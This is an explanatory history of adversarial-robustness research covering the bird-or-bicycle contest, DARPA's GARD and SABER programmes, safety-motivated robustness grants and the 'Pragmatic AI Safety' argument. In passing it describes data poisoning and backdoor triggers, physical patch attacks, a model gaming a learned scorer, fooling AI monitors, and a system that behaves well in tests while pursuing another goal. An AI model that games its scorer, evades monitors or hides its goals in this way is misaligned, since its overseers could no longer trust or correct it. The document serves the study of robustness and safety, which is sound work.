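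It's unclear why the contest stalled, but it would have been expensive to run. Every attack needed several human judges, and the organisers also planned a board to hear appeals. They expected to have too little money to offer a prize on every defence. They had also dropped the limit on how far an attack could change an image, so they had to write detailed rules about which images counted as birds. Entrants asked what "occluded" meant and how a picture differed from a depiction.

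Contests based on small changes did not have this problem. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) shows that one of them completed both rounds and produced final results. In that contest, attackers looked for the smallest change that would fool a network. The idea of unrestricted attacks survived, and *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later contest on much the same principle, but most research on images kept using distance limits. A student who entered the field in 2020 and wanted to compete could have submitted an entry to RobustBench, but the bird-or-bicycle contest had still not started.

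### Research problems and real threats

People who worked on alignment noticed the dispute. Shah (2018) included Gilmer and colleagues' paper in the highlights of *Alignment Newsletter #28*. Olsson later gave a talk and wrote an essay, which she also shared with alignment researchers, separating two reasons to care about adversarial examples. They are an unsolved research problem, because nobody knows how to build a network that withstands them. They may also be part of a real-world threat model, in which a specific person uses them to do a specific kind of harm. The first reason can hold without the second. A network that misreads a stop sign after a change too small to see is puzzling and worth explaining, even if vandals would always choose to knock the sign down instead.

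Olsson thought machine learning experts usually knew the difference, but journalists and policymakers often missed it. She saw a similar confusion in agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research, where people also struggled to explain whether they were solving a puzzle or carrying out a plan to prevent harm.

One reader doubted that the experts were so clear about it. Many papers presented a new kind of adversarial example without explaining why, or gave a practical motive where a research motive would have fit better. The reader suggested that researchers might see their work as a research problem but call it practical because they thought reviewers expected that. Newcomers who read these papers may have learned that a sentence about self-driving cars was all a paper needed to say about danger.

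### What researchers wrote about the purpose of their work

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring papers to include a broader impact statement on the ethics of the work and its consequences for society. *Adversarial for Good* (2021) used these statements to study the values of robustness researchers. Its authors searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for terms such as "robust", "attack" and "poison", found 154 matches, and selected by hand the 91 about attacks on machine learning systems or defences against them.

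Of these, 88 had an impact statement. The conference had singled out 16 papers in the sample for distinction, and the four wrote their questions after reading most of them. All four coded those 16, and two of the four, chosen at random, coded each of the other papers. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| What the impact statement did | Statements, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Treated robustness as a goal in itself | 62 |
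| Mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or future work | 58 |
| Mentioned some negative effect | 45 |
| Treated attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 |
| Named a possible use of the work | 36 |
| Mentioned harm to security | 23 |
| Mentioned other harm to society | 13 |
| Discussed the ethics of doing the research | 5 |

The study's main complaint differed from that of Gilmer and colleagues. It called for researchers to build attacks for people whom AI systems watch or treat unfairly, such as someone who wants to avoid facial recognition. It found that most researchers assumed a system should resist attack whatever people used it for. Only 11 statements clearly departed from this view, often by pointing out that whether a system should resist attack depends on where it is used.

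The study had no category for catastrophic risk, so it doesn't show how many researchers had catastrophe in mind. Someone who wrote that robustness would help people keep control of advanced AI would probably have been counted among the 62. The limited indirect evidence suggests more ordinary concerns. When researchers named a use, it was mostly self-driving cars or health care, and the security harm they mentioned most often was the misuse of a published attack.

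This doesn't reveal much about researchers' private beliefs, because the statements were compulsory and most did little more than repeat the paper. The sample also mixes newcomers with established researchers. The funding figures are more reliable, at least for the 83 papers that disclosed their funding. Of all 91 papers, 60 had funding from civilian government, 32 from the military and 28 from industry, and many had more than one source. Only 9 named a non-profit or some other funder, the group that would include most foundations worried about catastrophe.

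### Whether failing at the small problem taught anything

Alex Ray, a machine learning researcher, described whole rooms of research posters on variations of small-change attacks and defences. In nearly all of them, researchers promised that their work would help with AI safety, alignment, robustness or generalisation, and Ray thinks nearly all of those promises were wrong. This is one person's recollection rather than a count. But if it is roughly right, robustness researchers did talk about safety, and a newcomer could have picked up the word without encountering the worry about catastrophe.

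Ray also had technical objections. Adversarial training removes errors that researchers already know how to find. This makes a system more useful but leaves the errors they can't find. A network trained against one kind of attack often remains vulnerable to others. Ray conceded that training against a wide enough range of strong attacks might eventually work, and that the method has some place in machine learning. But Ray did not consider it a good route to aligning very advanced AI.

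The best reply is that small changes are the simplest case of a general problem, making a system behave well on its worst input and not just on a typical one, and were never meant to cover every danger. A network that withstands every change that keeps the correct label must also withstand the tiny ones, so researchers who can't make a network withstand tiny changes can't give the broader guarantee either. Stanislav Fort made a bolder version of this claim in the title of a post listed on LessWrong's *Adversarial Examples (AI)*, calling the image problem "a baby version of general AI alignment".

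The reply is right that failure on small changes rules out the broader guarantee, but success on them proves little, as the handwritten digits with altered backgrounds showed. It therefore justifies studying the problem much better than it justifies a paper that raises the score by half a point. By 2014 researchers knew that networks were easy to fool, but only years of serious attempts could show how hard this was to fix. Carlini later presented this difficulty to alignment researchers as a "cautionary tale" in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

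In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame a decade of poor progress partly on people who chased better scores without rigorous, standardised testing. They do not think the narrowness of the problem was the main mistake. For language models they want simpler goals that are easier to measure, which is nearly the opposite of what Gilmer and colleagues asked for. Simple goals make it easier to see whether a method works, while realistic ones make it more likely that the answer matters outside the test.

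The connection between adversarial examples and catastrophe depends on whether anything would search for the inputs that make a dangerous system fail worst. A criminal might, and so might the system itself if it chooses its actions by how highly a learned model rates them. A powerful enough search will then tend to find actions that the model rates highly by mistake. This was a good reason for someone worried about advanced AI to study adversarial examples. But such a search wouldn't be limited to images within 8/255 of an ordinary photograph, so that person would have learned more from the bird-or-bicycle contest than from the leaderboard.

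## DARPA's GARD programme and its military threat model

In February 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military, launched a four-year programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). It funded more realistic research than the "toy games" that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised less than a year earlier.

GARD was concerned with an enemy who deceives an AI system through the images or sounds it receives. DARPA's launch announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives the example of a visibly altered stop sign. A person could still read it, but a self-driving car's software mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, so a real car might have sped through the junction. Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out that a vandal could simply knock the sign down. Hava Siegelmann,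 who managed the programme, said that people had "rushed ahead" with machine learning and paid little attention to its weaknesses.

### What DARPA asked for

Apart from the stop sign, DARPA shared much of Gilmer and colleagues' view. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the agency described the usual measures of robustness as "simplistic" and less relevant to security. It considered adversarial training promising but slow, and useless against changes outside the chosen distance limit. It wanted defences against whole classes of attack and refused to fund work that defended only against specific attacks.

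GARD's attackers could adjust pixels, poison the training data, or alter the object in front of the camera. Poisoning means slipping altered examples into the training data so that the network learns something wrong. A physical attack could be as simple as putting stickers on a street sign. DARPA considered physical attacks especially important because they get past defences that protect only images already inside the computer. Attackers might know everything about the network, or only be able to send it inputs and see the answers. If they had no access at all, they would have to hope that an attack built on another network would transfer.

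Every team had to defend systems that process still images, and also audio, video or both. The images had to come from collections as large as ImageNet. Later phases added multiple cameras or microphones, and then combinations of different sensors.

DARPA divided the work into theory, defences and a testbed, and barred organisations working on theory or defences from also building the testbed. This addressed a problem that Croce and Hein described a year later: the people who propose a defence usually also choose how to test it.

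Another rule required teams to rely on published attacks and barred them from developing new ones for their research. The testbed's builders would add attacks as other researchers published them, and adapt them to the tests. This rule fitted the field's experience less well, because Athalye and colleagues had repeatedly broken defences with attacks designed for each one. A defence that survived every published attack might still fail against an unpublished attack from an enemy who had studied it.

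GARD was less military than DARPA's sponsorship would suggest. DARPA called it basic research, excluded attacks on military and other government systems, and said that the tests would not imitate any particular military system. The military purpose is clearer in a March 2019 DARPA budget document, *Defense Research Sciences*, which describes the techniques as essential if the Pentagon is to rely on machine learning "in contested environments", where an enemy may interfere.

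### Targets that were hard to reach

GARD had two main scores. Let N be a system's accuracy with no attack and no defence, and P its accuracy under attack with no defence. B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, such as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new one. Then:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

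DFOM, the "defense figure of merit", is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence wins back. DIBD, the "defense improvement over baseline defense", compares that gain with the gain from the existing defence. DARPA set these minimum targets:

| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| Third | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

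The CIFAR-10 leaderboard gives a rough idea of how ambitious the targets were. On it, N is 94.78 percent, P is 0, B is 44.04 for Mądry and colleagues' network, and M is 73.71 for the best entry. That entry would have a DFOM of 0.78 and a DIBD of 1.67, meeting both targets for the first phase but only one for the second. Even a perfect defence would have a DIBD of only 2.15, because Mądry and colleagues' network already recovers almost half of the lost accuracy. A DIBD of 3 is possible only where the existing defence recovers less than a third, and a DIBD of 100 only where it recovers less than 1 percent. DARPA may have expected existing defences to do that badly on sound and video, which few researchers had studied.

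The CIFAR-10 comparison is loose because GARD used larger images and some of its attackers knew less about the network. DARPA also planned to consider computing time, energy use and the number of tries an attacker needed, which a leaderboard that ranks by one percentage would not show. It accepted that a defence might meet its target and still require too many resources to be practical.

### The companies and universities

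DARPA chose 17 organisations for GARD, according to a report by the news site Protocol quoted in Slashdot's *DARPA is Pouring Millions Into a New AI Defense Program*. DARPA budgeted $6.1 million for the programme in 2019 and requested $17.2 million for 2020.

Intel was the prime contractor for one team, with the Georgia Institute of Technology as its partner. It described the four-year project's value only as "multimillion-dollar". The team tried to make systems that detect objects in images and videos check whether their detections were coherent in space, time and meaning. Such a check might flag a person who vanishes from one frame of a video and reappears in the next. Intel also demonstrated a T-shirt that confused an AI system. It gave both scientific and commercial reasons for taking part, including security for "the broader industry and our customers".

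A University of Maryland team under Tom Goldstein received $3.1 million. *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, from the university's computing institute, UMIACS, lists copyright filters, stock-market bots, terrorist detection and fake-news detectors among the systems the team planned to study. Gilmer and colleagues gave copyright filters as one example of a system that people have a real motive to fool. The Maryland team also wanted mathematical proofs that certain attacks could not succeed.

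Through GARD, the military paid companies to research robustness. Companies also funded such research themselves, as the funding disclosures counted in *Adversarial for Good* show, and Google employed several of the researchers who started the field.

### The tools and the handover

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced a set of free tools from researchers at Google Research, IBM, the University of Chicago, the research organisation MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies:

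- Armory is a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, which researchers can change and run again.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences. It existed before GARD, whose researchers expanded it and used it inside Armory.
- APRICOT is a dataset for studying physical patches, which are patterns that an attacker puts in a scene to fool a system that detects objects.
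- Google's Self-Study repository contains defences that are broken on purpose, so that researchers can practise finding the faults.

These tools are probably GARD's best contribution. RobustBench had made tests repeatable for small changes to images, and GARD's researchers extended the idea to physical attacks, which were much harder to compare between laboratories. DARPA required at least one physical test in every phase. The Self-Study repository was especially useful to newcomers because it taught them to doubt a defence before publishing one. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD by then, compared this openness to cryptography, where letting outsiders attack a system helps improve it.

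In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said that the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which works to spread AI through the department. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports his example of a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus. This is a better example than the stop sign, because the enemy can't simply remove a tank it needs. Turek called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art", but the best defences still failed on about a quarter of the photographs in CIFAR-10. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in 2024 and nothing in 2025, as the programme was ending.

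### SABER, the successor programme

A year after the handover, DARPA still could not say how easily an enemy might fool the military's AI. Its *SABER* programme page described the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" because nobody had shown that the attacks worked in real operations. GARD could hardly have settled this, since its rules excluded military systems.

DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). SABER is a 24-month effort to build a red team that attacks self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft under battlefield conditions. Proposals were due in May 2025, so on that schedule the work runs into 2027.

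DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives the rules for the programme's exercises. Each exercise lasts at least seven days. The attackers may combine physical patches with hacking and electronic warfare, and must deal with vehicles that carry several sensors. DARPA will vary how much information they get about their target to see how much it helps. The programme does not aim to build defences, though the attackers will share their findings with the defenders. The programme also covers ways to attack an enemy's AI drones. Language models are out of scope, although DARPA acknowledges that experience of attacking them may be useful.

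SABER is much harder for a newcomer to join than GARD was. GARD's teams were expected to publish papers, and anyone could download the tools. Participants in SABER's exercises need at least a Secret clearance, and DARPA reviews any paper before publication. University students who are not US citizens can join only if they count as "U.S. persons", such as permanent residents, and must stay away from the classified parts. A researcher might still become very good at attacking AI systems there, but would have trouble telling a safety organisation what they had learned.

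### An enemy outside the system

GARD and research on catastrophic risk both deal with AI systems that fail badly under unusual conditions, but they make different assumptions about why this happens:

| | GARD | Catastrophic-risk research |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the failure | An enemy alters the inputs or the training data | An attacker, an unfamiliar situation or the system's own goals |
| The system's aims | Its owner's aims | Possibly not what its makers intended |
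| What the system does | Mostly recognises, locates and predicts things | Plans and acts, perhaps more capably than people |
| The right answer | People can check it | People may be unable to judge it |
| Harm | A car crash, a missed tank or damaged infrastructure | Mass death or permanent loss of human control |
| After a failure | The owner can repair the system | People may have no second chance |

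Much of what GARD assumed about the attacker also applies to AI safety. DARPA left general resistance to random noise out of the programme because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that noise would almost never produce. Carlini described this worst-case thinking to alignment researchers, and it applies even without a human attacker. The work on poisoned data is relevant too. An attacker can use such data to plant a backdoor, which makes a network misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. A system that behaved well in tests while pursuing a different goal could look much like a backdoored network from the outside.

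GARD's assumption about the system fits AI safety poorly. GARD treats the network as a tool of the defender whose only problem is that someone may deceive it, so a perfect defence would make it label everything correctly. But an AI agent that correctly recognises every person in a room may still try to harm them. DARPA excluded agent models and AI strategy as broad problems that belonged in other programmes. It did let teams study how to protect systems with "substantial levels of autonomy", but the threat would still have come from outside the system.

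The two kinds of harm partly overlap. Siegelmann worried about "chaos" as machine learning spread through critical infrastructure, a concern similar to Amodei and colleagues' example of an agent that overloads a power grid. A deceived sensor could even contribute to mass death if a missile-warning system relied on it. A GARD researcher could do well without considering any of this, though, because the tests measured whether the system's answers were right. Siegelmann's model for a good defence was the immune system, which "wins and remembers the attack" and so responds better the next time, but this works only if the first attack is survivable.

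### Explainable AI, a different subject with the same funder

It would be easy to conclude that military money kept robustness researchers away from catastrophic risk, and that interpretability researchers escaped this because they had other funders. But DARPA also paid for interpretability, through its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The budget document for it, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), shows that it was the larger programme in GARD's first years:

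| Budget year | GARD | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none | $17.45 million |
| 2019 | $6.10 million | $18.83 million |
| 2020 (requested) | $17.24 million | $26.05 million |

Over 2019 and 2020 together, DARPA planned to spend almost twice as much on explanations as on GARD.

The programme's researchers were to build systems that explain their conclusions, and interfaces that present the explanations to users. DARPA wanted developers, users and senior leaders to "feel confident enough to deploy and use" AI, and wanted explanations that military users could understand and trust. Someone who fears that an AI system is hiding its goals, however, needs a way to find out when not to trust it. An explanation can satisfy users without accurately describing what happened inside the network, and such an explanation could make them more likely to use a dangerous system.

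DARPA funded both GARD and Explainable AI. The programmes studied different subjects, but the stated purpose of both was to make AI dependable enough for military use. This is evidence that studying explanations doesn't by itself lead people to worry about catastrophic risk. If it did, the aims of Explainable AI should have looked more like those of the mechanistic interpretability community. The evidence is limited, because explaining a decision to a soldier differs from working out a network's internal computations, and DARPA's aims don't show what the researchers it funded believed.

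It also doesn't show that military funding turned anyone away. Many robustness researchers without military funding also wrote about self-driving cars and health care, and a researcher who took DARPA's money may have had private worries about extinction that progress reports didn't cover. A better test of the funder's effect would compare research on the same subject under different funders. Grants for robustness research from philanthropists worried about catastrophe come close to allowing that comparison.

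## Safety money and a muted safety message in robustness research

DARPA paid for robustness research because enemies might deceive the military's AI. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for much the same research because it worried about catastrophe from advanced AI. Around 2021 it gave grants to twelve researchers to study robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

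In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, also tried to interest ordinary machine learning researchers in safety. He and three co-authors published a list of open problems that began with robustness. They left out a full discussion of extinction because they expected many academics to reject it. Hendrycks's advisers were Dawn Song, one of the twelve grantees, and Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt had received $1.1 million in December 2019 for student research on robustness and other subjects, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, a copy of the funder's record.

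### The twelve grants

| Researcher | University | Career stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | Professor | $1,430,000 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | Early career | $730,000 |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | Early career | $590,000 |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | Early career | $330,792 |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | Early career | $330,792 |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | Professor | $330,000 |
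| Dawn Song | Berkeley | Professor | $330,000 |
| David Wagner | Berkeley | Professor | $330,000 |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | Early career | $320,000 |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | Professor | $300,000 |
| Cihang Xie | Santa Cruz | Early career | $265,000 |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Berkeley | Postdoctoral | $87,829 |
| **Total** | | | **$5,374,413** |

Xie's grant dates from January 2021, and Raghunathan's, Santurkar's, and Jia's date from August 2021. Santurkar's appears in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*, and Jia's appears in Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. All the grants except Raghunathan's covered three years.

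The total was small by military standards. DARPA requested more than three times as much for GARD in 2020 alone. A doctoral student in the United States costs roughly $100,000 a year, so even if the universities had spent all the money on students, it would have supported about 18 for three years.

Open Philanthropy gave 58 percent of the money to five researchers who were already well known for their work on robustness. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras had written the 2017 paper on adversarial training with two others, Wagner had helped to break published defences, and Hein had built AutoAttack with Francesco Croce. Since all five already worked on robustness, anyone the grants drew into the field was more likely to be one of their students.

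Open Philanthropy published only a sentence or two about each grant. It didn't explain how a network that withstands altered photographs would make advanced AI safer, and didn't mention recruitment. It was more open about recruitment when it granted $1.5 million that year to Percy Liang at Stanford for work on safety and alignment. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* records the hope that the money would "build a pipeline for younger researchers".

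The professors almost certainly knew why the funder was interested. Open Philanthropy listed the grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and staff at several of the universities reviewed the grant descriptions before publication. A student paid from a grant might never have seen the descriptions.

### What the grantees did next

Two of the twelve later took prominent safety posts at OpenAI. In 2023 Mądry became head of its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could contribute to catastrophes such as biological attacks. OpenAI moved him to other work in 2024. Kolter joined the company's board in August 2024 and soon became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions about new models.

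The grants may not have caused either move. Both men were leading researchers whom OpenAI might have wanted anyway, and almost everyone had become more alarmed about AI by 2023. The funder may also have picked people who were already open to arguments about safety.

Among the other grantees, Song co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Schmidt helped build very large open collections of captioned images, which other people use to train new models. This work is linked to robustness because networks trained on such collections perform better on unfamiliar pictures, but it also helps people build more capable systems.

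Several grantees carried on with robustness research. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), which Brendel co-wrote, proposes a way to test attacks. It alters a defended network so that a correct attack must succeed, then runs the attack. If the attack fails, it is faulty, and its failure against the original network is not evidence of robustness. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed it. The test is useful to anyone who has to judge a safety claim, whether or not they think about catastrophe.

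Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where Open Philanthropy gave her another $343,235 to study adversarial examples. Her ICLR profile, *Aditi Raghunathan*, describes her aim as making machine learning more reliable and robust. Open Philanthropy gave Xie $114,000 more to support two graduate students. One of Hein's doctoral students now works on the robustness of models that handle both images and text, and tests OpenAI's models as a freelancer.

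The effects of safety funding on these researchers can't be cleanly separated from the effects of their other funding. Raghunathan's group, for example, also had support from Apple, Google and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropy set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. If one of her students became worried about extinction, nobody could tell which funding had led to it. The safest conclusion is that the grants let established researchers do more of what they already did, under a heading that mentioned AI safety. Open Philanthropy later gave Matthias Bethge at Tübingen $575,000 for robustness research with the same stated purpose, so it evidently still liked the idea.

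### Catherine Olsson's path

Catherine Olsson investigated at least nine of the twelve grants, some with her colleagues Daniel Dewey or Nick Beckstead. She had helped organise the bird-or-bicycle contest at Google Brain, so she knew the field's disputes first-hand. Her distinction between a research problem and a real threat may explain why someone who doubted the story about altered stop signs would still pay for robustness research.

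She then joined Anthropic, an AI company whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and worked on interpretability. In 2022 she was the first author of a paper on "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text.

Her career shows that a person could move between the two fields. It's weaker evidence that robustness research made her care about catastrophe, because the contest already had links to alignment research and she was probably thinking about the subject before she gave out any money. Her move also doesn't prove that interpretability was the better field, since a new company with a strong interpretability team was attractive for many reasons.

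### One set of problems, two explanations

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), written for academics, proposed four areas of research. Robustness meant building systems that withstand attacks and rare events, and monitoring meant noticing when something is going wrong. Alignment meant building systems that pursue human values, and "external safety" covered risks in how people handle AI, such as cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Carlini wrote the paper with Steinhardt and OpenAI's John Schulman, who had both co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016.

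"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines ML safety research as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Readers who feared extinction could take "long-term" to include it, while others could read the whole phrase as ordinary engineering caution.

The examples in the introduction also came from ordinary engineering. One was the Boeing 737 MAX, on which Boeing took shortcuts to keep up with competitors, and 346 people died in two crashes. Hendrycks and colleagues also cited a US Department of Defense report which found that people make about 75 percent of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. They used it to argue that researchers shouldn't wait for dangerous systems to exist before working on safety. People worried about extinction make the same argument, but an engineer could accept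 this version without believing that AI might kill everyone.

For adversarial robustness, they gave the example of a network that detects malicious software. The network fails if an attacker can disguise the software to avoid detection, even if the disguise involves large changes. They therefore asked researchers not to rely too heavily on any one simplified rule, including the Lp limits behind the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. They suggested studying visible changes, attacks that the defender has never seen, and defences that compare several cameras. Their request was similar to the one Gilmer and colleagues had made three years earlier, but friendlier in tone.

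In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published another version of the paper on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom already worried about AI. They explained that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of existential risk. In the forum version they covered many of the same problems and gave existential risk as the reason to work on them.

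Here robustness had a different purpose. Developers might train one model to score outcomes by human standards and a second to get the highest score it can. The second model would in effect attack the first by searching for its mistakes. If the scoring model were robust enough, gaming it would be harder than doing what people wanted. Hendrycks and Woodside added that models that monitor other AI systems for destructive behaviour must also be hard to fool.

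They used this argument to defend image research too. In 2022 the known attacks on image networks were much stronger than those on text models, because an attacker could follow the gradient. Someone learning to withstand a powerful optimiser could practise on images first. This is a better reason for someone worried about AI safety to study altered photographs than the stop-sign examples, but Hendrycks and colleagues had not included it in the paper's section on adversarial robustness.

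### The case for metrics and small model problems

Hendrycks and Woodside's post was part of the series "Pragmatic AI Safety", which argued for doing safety research the way machine learning researchers already worked. By Hendrycks's count, about 2 percent of NeurIPS papers in 2021 were related to safety, and he and Woodside wanted more than 30 percent. Far too few people were worried about extinction to write that many papers, so the plan depended on researchers who did not share that worry.

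They started from the view that machine learning advances when someone turns a vague goal into a number. With a good metric, people can compare methods that work in quite different ways, detect small gains they would otherwise miss, and settle arguments about whether a method worked. They were suspicious of metrics that rely on human judges, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent. The bird-or-bicycle contest, which relied on human judges and stalled, is some evidence for their view.

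A metric also needs a problem of manageable size. Hendrycks and Woodside recommended "microcosms", small problems that share the important features of a large one. Their example was testing a racing bicycle in a wind tunnel, because a shape that does well in the tunnel will probably do well on the road. Image classification had served as a microcosm for machine learning as a whole, since many techniques that first worked on photographs later worked on text and speech.

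They accepted that some small problems leave out too much. The 8/255 limit on pixel changes may be one of them. Gilmer and colleagues' digits with altered backgrounds had shown that success under a small-change rule might not carry over to other kinds of change, so such a rule could be a poor guide to real-world robustness.

Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that people would outlast methods. New machine learning techniques regularly make older ones useless, which they compared to a tsunami. Someone who cared about safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that still mattered in 2022, but could have trained students, some of whom would have been professors by then with students of their own. On this view, a robustness paper could be worth writing even if its defence soon failed.

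This is a good argument for recruiting people, but it assumes they stay interested in safety after the original problem is no longer popular. A researcher who cares about benchmark scores can move to the next popular benchmark instead.

### How they rated robustness

Hendrycks and Woodside rated each research area on importance, neglectedness (how few people were working on it) and tractability (how easy progress looked), with up to three points for each.

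| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI from seeking power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Detecting hidden behaviour planted in a model | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency, including interpretability | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Adversarial robustness got the lowest score for neglectedness because so many people already worked on it. Only parts of it were considered neglected, such as tests on very large models and attacks not specified in advance. Students had difficulty working on very large models because universities rarely had enough computing power. Newcomers would find it easiest to join the crowded part of the field, where one more person would make the least difference.

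Hendrycks and Woodside, both deeply worried about extinction, rated interpretability even lower than robustness in 2022. They thought it was well funded and popular, but said it had struggled to find a good approach and hadn't met its own goals. They were judging a wide area that included DARPA's kind of explanations. They criticized its results and weren't asking which field made its researchers worry.

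On that question they briefly claimed that robustness was "helpful for safety community building efforts and improving safety culture". They used "safety culture" to mean the habits and shared attitudes that lead people to take danger seriously. Elsewhere in the series they explained that building very reliable systems requires thinking about rare disasters, while raising average accuracy does not.

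The mechanism is plausible because attacking a network means searching for its worst case, and a student who spends years doing this may start to ask what the worst case would be for a much more powerful system. But Hendrycks and Woodside offered no evidence that this happened often, and students could do well in the CIFAR-10 competition without asking that question.

### Taking the problem and leaving the reason

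The muted message made safety research easier to join. Hendrycks reported from his own experience in the field that many machine learning researchers rolled their eyes at talk of alignment, and that "safety" was close to a toxic word. The word was becoming more acceptable, he said, because people associated it with respectable subjects such as adversarial robustness. A student with a sceptical supervisor could work on one of the paper's problems without defending a prediction about extinction.

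If "safety" became respectable by standing for robustness, the word's meaning could also change. A researcher could truthfully say they worked on safety and mean only that their network made fewer mistakes. Alex Ray's recollection of research posters suggests that some people used the word loosely.

The two explanations also went to different audiences. Academics who had never worried about extinction got the research problems, while forum readers who already worried about it got the reasons for working on them. This could help with selection by giving worried people a respectable career, but it was a poor way to produce conversion, because the people who needed persuading received the version without the argument. The post containing the argument was public, but a robustness student had no particular reason to look for it on a forum for effective altruists.

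Hendrycks's own career fits this pattern. As a student he took advice to go into AI to reduce existential risk, and he chose his research with that aim. He found problems to work on, published papers and built a reputation in robustness, but his concern about existential risk came first. Someone who came to the same problems through the paper alone would have started with the technical questions instead.

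In the series, Hendrycks and Woodside warned that research with an indirect link to extinction could drift from its purpose, especially when done by people who had never cared much about that purpose. Even people who had cared might come to value the stand-in goal for itself. They proposed that researchers and funders who worried about extinction stay involved and keep the field focused on relevant problems. The plan could therefore work without converting everyone, as long as enough people who knew the purpose influenced what the others did.

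They had little visible success with the CIFAR-10 competition, which kept its 8/255 rule. The later grants to Xie and Raghunathan went to university groups for further work on robustness and adversarial examples, and the funder didn't ask for a wider threat model in its brief descriptions of the grants. Researchers elsewhere did begin studying a wider range of attacks, but they had strong reasons to do so because of language models, regardless of the paper.

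The growth of safety research is just as hard to interpret. By 2026, most safety papers at the leading conferences had no verified link to a safety organisation or funder. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted this outcome, and the paper may have helped make safety a normal research subject. But public alarm about AI rose greatly after 2022 and would have drawn people into the field anyway.

Researchers may not have needed to mute the safety message for long. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and other prominent people signed it. Either academics had become much more willing to discuss extinction in less than two years, or more of them had already been willing than Hendrycks thought.

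### Whether researchers had to change anything

Morgan Rogers, who favoured more theoretical work, made a related objection to the series. Rogers took its message to be that machine learning researchers could make real progress on safety "without really changing what they're doing". Rogers thought that reducing safety to a search for good metrics misunderstood the problem, and asked how facts about conferences and doctoral students would help anyone persuade the field to care.

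In a reply that Hendrycks had not reviewed, Woodside said that the post was about how machine learning research works and that the safety proposals came later in the series. He argued that researchers in the field had an excellent record of solving technical problems by trial and measurement, while mathematical theory had produced little of practical use in deep learning. He said that anyone convinced that trial and measurement could never make AI safe should work on theory anyway, but he was not convinced of this himself. He also pointed out that the series firmly opposed making AI more capable in the name of safety.

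Rogers answered that iterative engineering might well help, but that plenty of people were already doing it and some of their experience would be more useful in the theoretical work the series dismissed. Rogers added that theorists had predicted some failures of machine learning systems before anyone saw them in practice.

Woodside's reply is convincing about method. It also shows that the series asked for one real change. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to measure whether a safety technique also made AI more capable in general, and to avoid techniques that did. Many language model researchers would have had to give up projects or defend them in a new way.

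Robustness researchers, however, could meet this demand without doing anything new. Adversarial training usually makes an image network less accurate on ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to speed up AI. This was one of the best reasons to open the field to people who weren't worried about extinction, since they would probably do little harm. It also means Rogers was largely right about this field. A student who had been raising CIFAR-10 scores in 2020 could read the paper in 2021 and continue the same work, now describing it as safety research.

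## Robustness researchers after the arrival of language models

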